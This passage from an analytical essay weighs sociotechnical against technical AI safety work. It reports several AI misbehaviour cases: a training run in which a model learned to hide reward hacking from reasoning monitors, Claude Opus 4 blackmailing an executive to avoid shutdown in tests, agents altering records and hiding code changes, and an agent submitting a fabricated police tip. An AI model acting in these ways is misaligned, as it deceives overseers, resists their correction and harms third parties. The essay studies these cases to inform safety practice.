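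Dobbe found a similar imbalance in the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, to which 96 experts contributed. In Dobbe's view, the report partly acknowledges that safety is more than a technical matter but otherwise ignores this, because it concentrates on technical ways to reduce risk. The report recommends system safety at the start of its discussion of risk management but leaves it out of the executive summary, which is probably all that many officials read.

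"Ignore" is too strong a word for how the authors treat causes, since Dobbe also credits them with discussing competitive pressure and how much less governments know than companies. It describes their remedies more fairly. If competition leads companies to neglect safety, better tests of models will not remove the incentive. The example fits a pattern of researchers doing less than the word "sociotechnical" implies, though there is no sign that anyone was pretending.

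The study by De and colleagues comes closest to addressing motive. They analysed 75 public documents, 25 each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for how the companies wrote about safety, trust, responsibility and related subjects. All three described safety as a duty shared with users and governments, but were vague about who would answer for actual harm. Anthropic welcomed collaboration while asking for regulation to be "as surgical as possible". OpenAI wrote that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in its development. It presented the gradual release of its products as a way to bring people into the conversation, though under this approach the public joins in after the company has decided what to release.

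This is good evidence that the companies' idea of participation leaves important decisions with them. It is weaker evidence that their engagement is merely symbolic, because De and colleagues studied what companies published rather than how they consulted anyone, and they acknowledge that public documents may not reflect internal practice. Wanting both public consultation and narrowly drafted laws is also not contradictory. Collective Constitutional AI shows how hard it is to judge from language alone, since participants had real influence over a list of principles but none over the company.

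### Sociotechnical arguments about extinction

There are some counterexamples to the part of the charge aimed at existential-risk researchers. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to fellow safety researchers in December 2023, the AI researcher David Krueger argued that alignment would not be enough to prevent extinction (Krueger 2023). One reason he gave was that safety benefits everyone, so each developer has too little incentive to pay for it. He imagined a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and other people bear almost all of that loss while the owner keeps the money.

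Progress in alignment could make this worse for a time, a period Krueger called the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a system that hardly does what its users want. A somewhat better aligned system is useful enough to sell, even though its makers do not understand it and cannot yet trust it. Keeping people in charge would also become a greater disadvantage as AI became faster, because an organisation may take weeks to discuss a result that an AI could act on in milliseconds.

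Krueger argued that even perfectly obedient AI would leave another problem. If everyone suddenly became a thousand times more capable, existing laws and customs might not be adequate. If only the head of one AI company did, that person would have extraordinary power. Krueger therefore wanted more technical work to support governance, and thought that humanity might have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time, which would affect releases far more than any evaluation DeepMind proposed.

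Critch's post on the Alignment Forum gave examples of how technical safety work can backfire. An obedient AI can help its user build a dangerous one. Tools for understanding models can help developers build more powerful models sooner. When researchers get better at making AI do what people want, companies almost always put the advance straight into their products, which speeds up the AI race. Critch called the real world "a complex sociotechnical system" and urged technical researchers to work out who would receive their ideas and how those people would use them.

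Krueger and Critch use the word substantively, since their arguments depend on incentives and institutions. But two people don't show how a whole community works, and some of what Krueger said supports the critics. In the talk, Krueger said that almost all the technical work people usually discussed was about alignment rather than governance. Krueger also credited FATE researchers with relevant expertise and complained that apparently nobody in the safety community understood them very well.

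Their meaning partly overlaps with Lazar and Nelson's. In opening remarks at the Stanford workshop, Lazar stressed incentives and power, which are also Krueger's and Critch's main concerns. But Krueger relies largely on thought experiments, and Critch on years of conversations about existential risk, whereas Nelson's thick alignment requires close study of how people use AI. They differ more over who should control technology. De and colleagues quote a passage from the *Science* article in favour of wider participation in steering it. Krueger warns against concentrated power but does not, in the talk, propose a role for the public, and Critch asks researchers to build better social models of their own.

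## The case for technical alignment work

Defenders of technical alignment work mostly answer the general complaint that safety researchers pay too much attention to models. They seldom address Lazar and Nelson, who called the technical agenda inadequate but not useless. The defenders' best arguments do not rely on the familiar reply that extinction matters more than other harms, and should interest someone who cares only about present harms.

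### Rules for a model that nobody can inspect

Laws, company policies and hospital procedures for AI all depend on an estimate of what a model will do. If nobody can predict or inspect the model, the people who write the rules are guessing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, though allies of Lazar and Nelson, accept a version of this argument. They call understanding how AI systems behave in different settings a prerequisite for preventing harm. They add that many researchers think watching a model's behaviour will not provide enough assurance, partly because a model might deceive its testers.

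Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives a good example. It describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this text as a boon for safety researchers, who can check it for problems. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed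 roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention hacking less.

If the 26 per cent rise is a fair guide to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became about 126 by the end, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. An inspector who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. A government that required companies to keep records of their models' reasoning could therefore be misled by those records, unless somebody understood how training changes what a model writes. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google's safety leads, Dragan and Popa (2026), give the run as an example of why the company does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

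Anthropic found a similar gap between passing a test and behaving well in general. In 2025 it tested Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company, where the model resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96 per cent of scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post. In one run the model read emails about plans to shut it down, then threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and that newer models no longer show it.

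How a company fixes such behaviour matters. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that, in experiments on older Claude models, training on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training a model on the rather different task of advising people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training still "often generalizes poorly". A follow-up to the blackmail research on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes four other kinds of failure, in which AI agents alter records, hide a code change, mislabel a transcript or coach a human.

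These findings support more technical research, since an official who saw only a test score could not tell which kind of training had produced it. But they are also good reason to distrust the resulting models and to want safeguards that still work when training has failed.

*Unsafe at any AUC* gives the best sociotechnical answer. It accepts that properties such as alignment and robustness are necessary for responsible design, but argues that they are not enough to establish safety, because accidents can happen when every component works as intended. Organisations also fail to act on what they know. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that its rubber seals could fail. More research on the seals would not have helped unless managers had acted on it. Google's training run has an organisational side too. The penalty was a mistake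 in the company's own process, and outsiders know about it because Google chose to publish it.

The critics thus concede that technical work is necessary. That doesn't show that knowledge of models is what safety lacks most.

### Narrow methods and broad views

A researcher can study only models and still believe that institutions matter just as much. Carlsmith says so openly, and Krueger and Critch have argued it at length. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* gives two more examples. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies will not achieve it without regulation. He thinks they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, thinks the existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7 per cent,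 given the political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety.

Neither was replying to Lazar and Nelson, but both hold views that count against the idea that technical researchers expect engineering to be enough. Those views are a weaker answer to a complaint about the field's output, because most people in a field could value governance while its funders and conferences reward only work on models.

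Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, offer a more theoretical defence of specialisation. They distinguish three things that researchers mean by "alignment":

- **Task reliability:** the AI does what its developers or users want.
- **Social judiciousness:** the AI does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. Jha and colleagues put Nelson's thick alignment here.
- **Takeover avoidance:** the AI does not pursue undesirable goals of its own in the real world.

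They advise researchers not to confuse differences of scientific scope with differences of policy. On this view, choosing to study AI takeover does not imply that social harms matter less.

However, Jha and colleagues also show that the work is hard to divide between separate teams, because reducing one risk can increase another. Researchers who worry about misinformation will want language models to make fewer factual errors, but researchers who worry about takeover may object because the same change makes the models more competent. A model that has more accurate information about its own situation may also be better able to scheme against its overseers or deliberately underperform in a test. Even if both teams succeed separately, somebody still has to decide whether the combined result is safe.

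Boeing's 737 MAX-8 shows what can happen when nobody properly checks how a system's parts work together. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. The subsystem differed in important ways in the MAX-8, but Boeing did not tell the pilots about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed. The engineers could divide the work, but someone needed the time and authority to check the whole. Business pressure had led Boeing to suppress many of the safety activities that might have included this check.

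### The limits of sociotechnical methods

Technical researchers can often tell whether a method has worked. For example, they try to produce a particular kind of misalignment in models called "model organisms", then see which remedies remove it. Transformer reports that the simplest methods of using weaker, trusted AI to help supervise stronger AI have worked better than Greenblatt expected. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

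This record does not by itself justify spending more on technical work. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. If he is right, extra money may do more good elsewhere. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replies that researchers have so far worked "on easy mode", with models that were not really superhuman. Supervising AI that is smarter than its supervisors is the harder problem, and rapid progress is bringing it closer.

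Sociotechnical methods have more trouble with general-purpose AI. System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one of the most precise of them, and an incident from July 2026 shows both how it works and where it struggles. Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, as Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the form for witnesses. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, though it had seen nobody and the site gave no description of the killer. For this test, the four steps of STPA might produce the following:

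1. **Losses:** detectives follow a false lead, suspicion falls on an innocent person, or the victim's family suffers distress.
2. **Control structure:** Anthropic's staff instruct the model and decide what it can reach. The model acts on websites, and its logs tell the staff what it did.
3. **Unsafe control actions:** the model submits an invented statement, staff allow submissions to live sites, or staff check the logs weeks late.
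4. **Loss scenarios:** staff forbid purchases and logins but forget about forms, for instance, or treat a routine test as too dull to monitor.

The analysis looks easy because the loss has already happened. Valenzuela and Harding record the Stanford workshop's objection that analysts may not know in advance which losses matter. The Philadelphia test was an extreme case of this problem, since the model landed on random pages and made up its own tasks. To predict this tip, an analyst would have had to think of police witness forms and every other kind of form on the web.

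Analysts can partly address the objection. Shalaleh Rismani, who presented the method, pointed out that they can repeat it as a system's components change. They can also describe losses more broadly. For example, the loss "the model sends false information to a stranger" covers the police form without mentioning the police, though a loss that general gives engineers less guidance about what to build.

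Public participation also has practical limits. After a talk by Marie-Therese Png about including people in the Global South, the audience asked how to choose participants when some affected communities do not yet use the technology, and how to keep long discussions from delaying justice. The objections to STPA and to participation came from a workshop that Lazar helped organise, so they are better read as self-criticism than as an attack on the sociotechnical approach.

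The sociotechnical side's strongest answer is that technical tests are also poor at finding dangers nobody has thought of. Cheng gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model that was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for that ability did not yet exist.

### What would have stopped the false tip?

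According to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the company's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and any destructive submission. But they did not forbid the model to fill in and send forms.

A better-aligned model would probably have understood that its developers did not want false evidence in a murder investigation, even though no rule mentioned it. Such judgement is valuable because it also applies to forms that nobody foresaw. A rule about forms would have helped only if the model obeyed it, which was not certain. In a separate incident described by Anderson, an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

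Better alignment would not have removed every risk. Even an entirely honest model might have wasted a little of the police's time by sending them a message saying that it was testing their form.

A technical block on submissions to live websites would have stopped the tip however badly the model behaved. Giving the model copies of web pages would have been even better, because researchers could then have watched it invent evidence without involving the police. People can enforce both of these access rules without improving the model.

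Most of the benefit of monitoring and reporting comes after the event. The police system's notification went to spam, and Anthropic found the tip in its own logs only on 28 September, more than ten weeks later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Somebody who read the logs the next morning could not have prevented the tip but could have had it withdrawn within a day. A quick withdrawal would have mattered much more if detectives had acted on the tip. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, but a filter limited to escapes would not have stopped a model that already had permission to be online.

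If Anthropic could have made only one change before July, it should have blocked submissions. The company controlled the test, and the block would have worked even if the model's judgement was poor. In October, Anthropic did restrict access, turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

Restricting what the model can do is a less reliable safeguard outside the laboratory. Anthropic sells Haiku 4.5 to businesses and developers, many of whom may have good reasons to let it submit forms. Each would have to set up their own restrictions, and some would do it badly. A better-aligned model would show better judgement in all those settings, provided that the training generalised.

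### One field or two

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should be defined only by the aim of reducing harm from AI, which both retraining the model and restricting its access would have done. They call this the Safety Conception and defend it against two narrower ones. One limits the field mainly to catastrophes from future AI, and the other treats it as a branch of safety engineering. They judge each by how well it explains what typical safety projects have in common and how much it would help reduce harm.

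Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to the catastrophic definition by pointing out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. A field that studied only catastrophes would separate two effects of the same cause. The engineering definition would exclude philosophical work on whether AI agents would seek power, as well as many proposals for governing AI. They find that definition in the sociotechnical framework of Weidinger and colleagues, so their criticism also applies to some of the critics of technical work.

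Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, an ethnographer in a hospital and an interpretability researcher both work on AI safety if they aim to reduce harm from AI, so neither can dismiss the other as outside the field. The definition does not give them a shared standard for judging each other's work. Nor is it a rebuttal of Lazar and Nelson, whom Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite as fellow advocates of a broader field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that AI companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams and that researchers on both kinds of harm publish in the same places. Jha and colleagues instead propose separate pools of reviewers and separate conferences for different ideals of alignment.

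The definition also doesn't settle which research funders should pay for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would rank projects by how much harm each is expected to prevent. They suspect that work on catastrophes would not rank highest, but they give no estimates, and the ranking depends heavily on probabilities that experts dispute. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Even 5 per cent implies an expected loss of 400 million of the eight billion people now alive. Somebody who thinks the risk is close to zero could accept the same definition and fund different research.

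The definition also leaves out part of what Lazar and Nelson wanted to discuss. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about power and legitimacy, on which they cite Lazar's work, do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. In their account, safety researchers largely take for granted that an outcome is harmful and study how to prevent it, so work that disputes what counts as harm often belongs to another field. The question "AI safety on whose terms?" would then often fall outside safety research.
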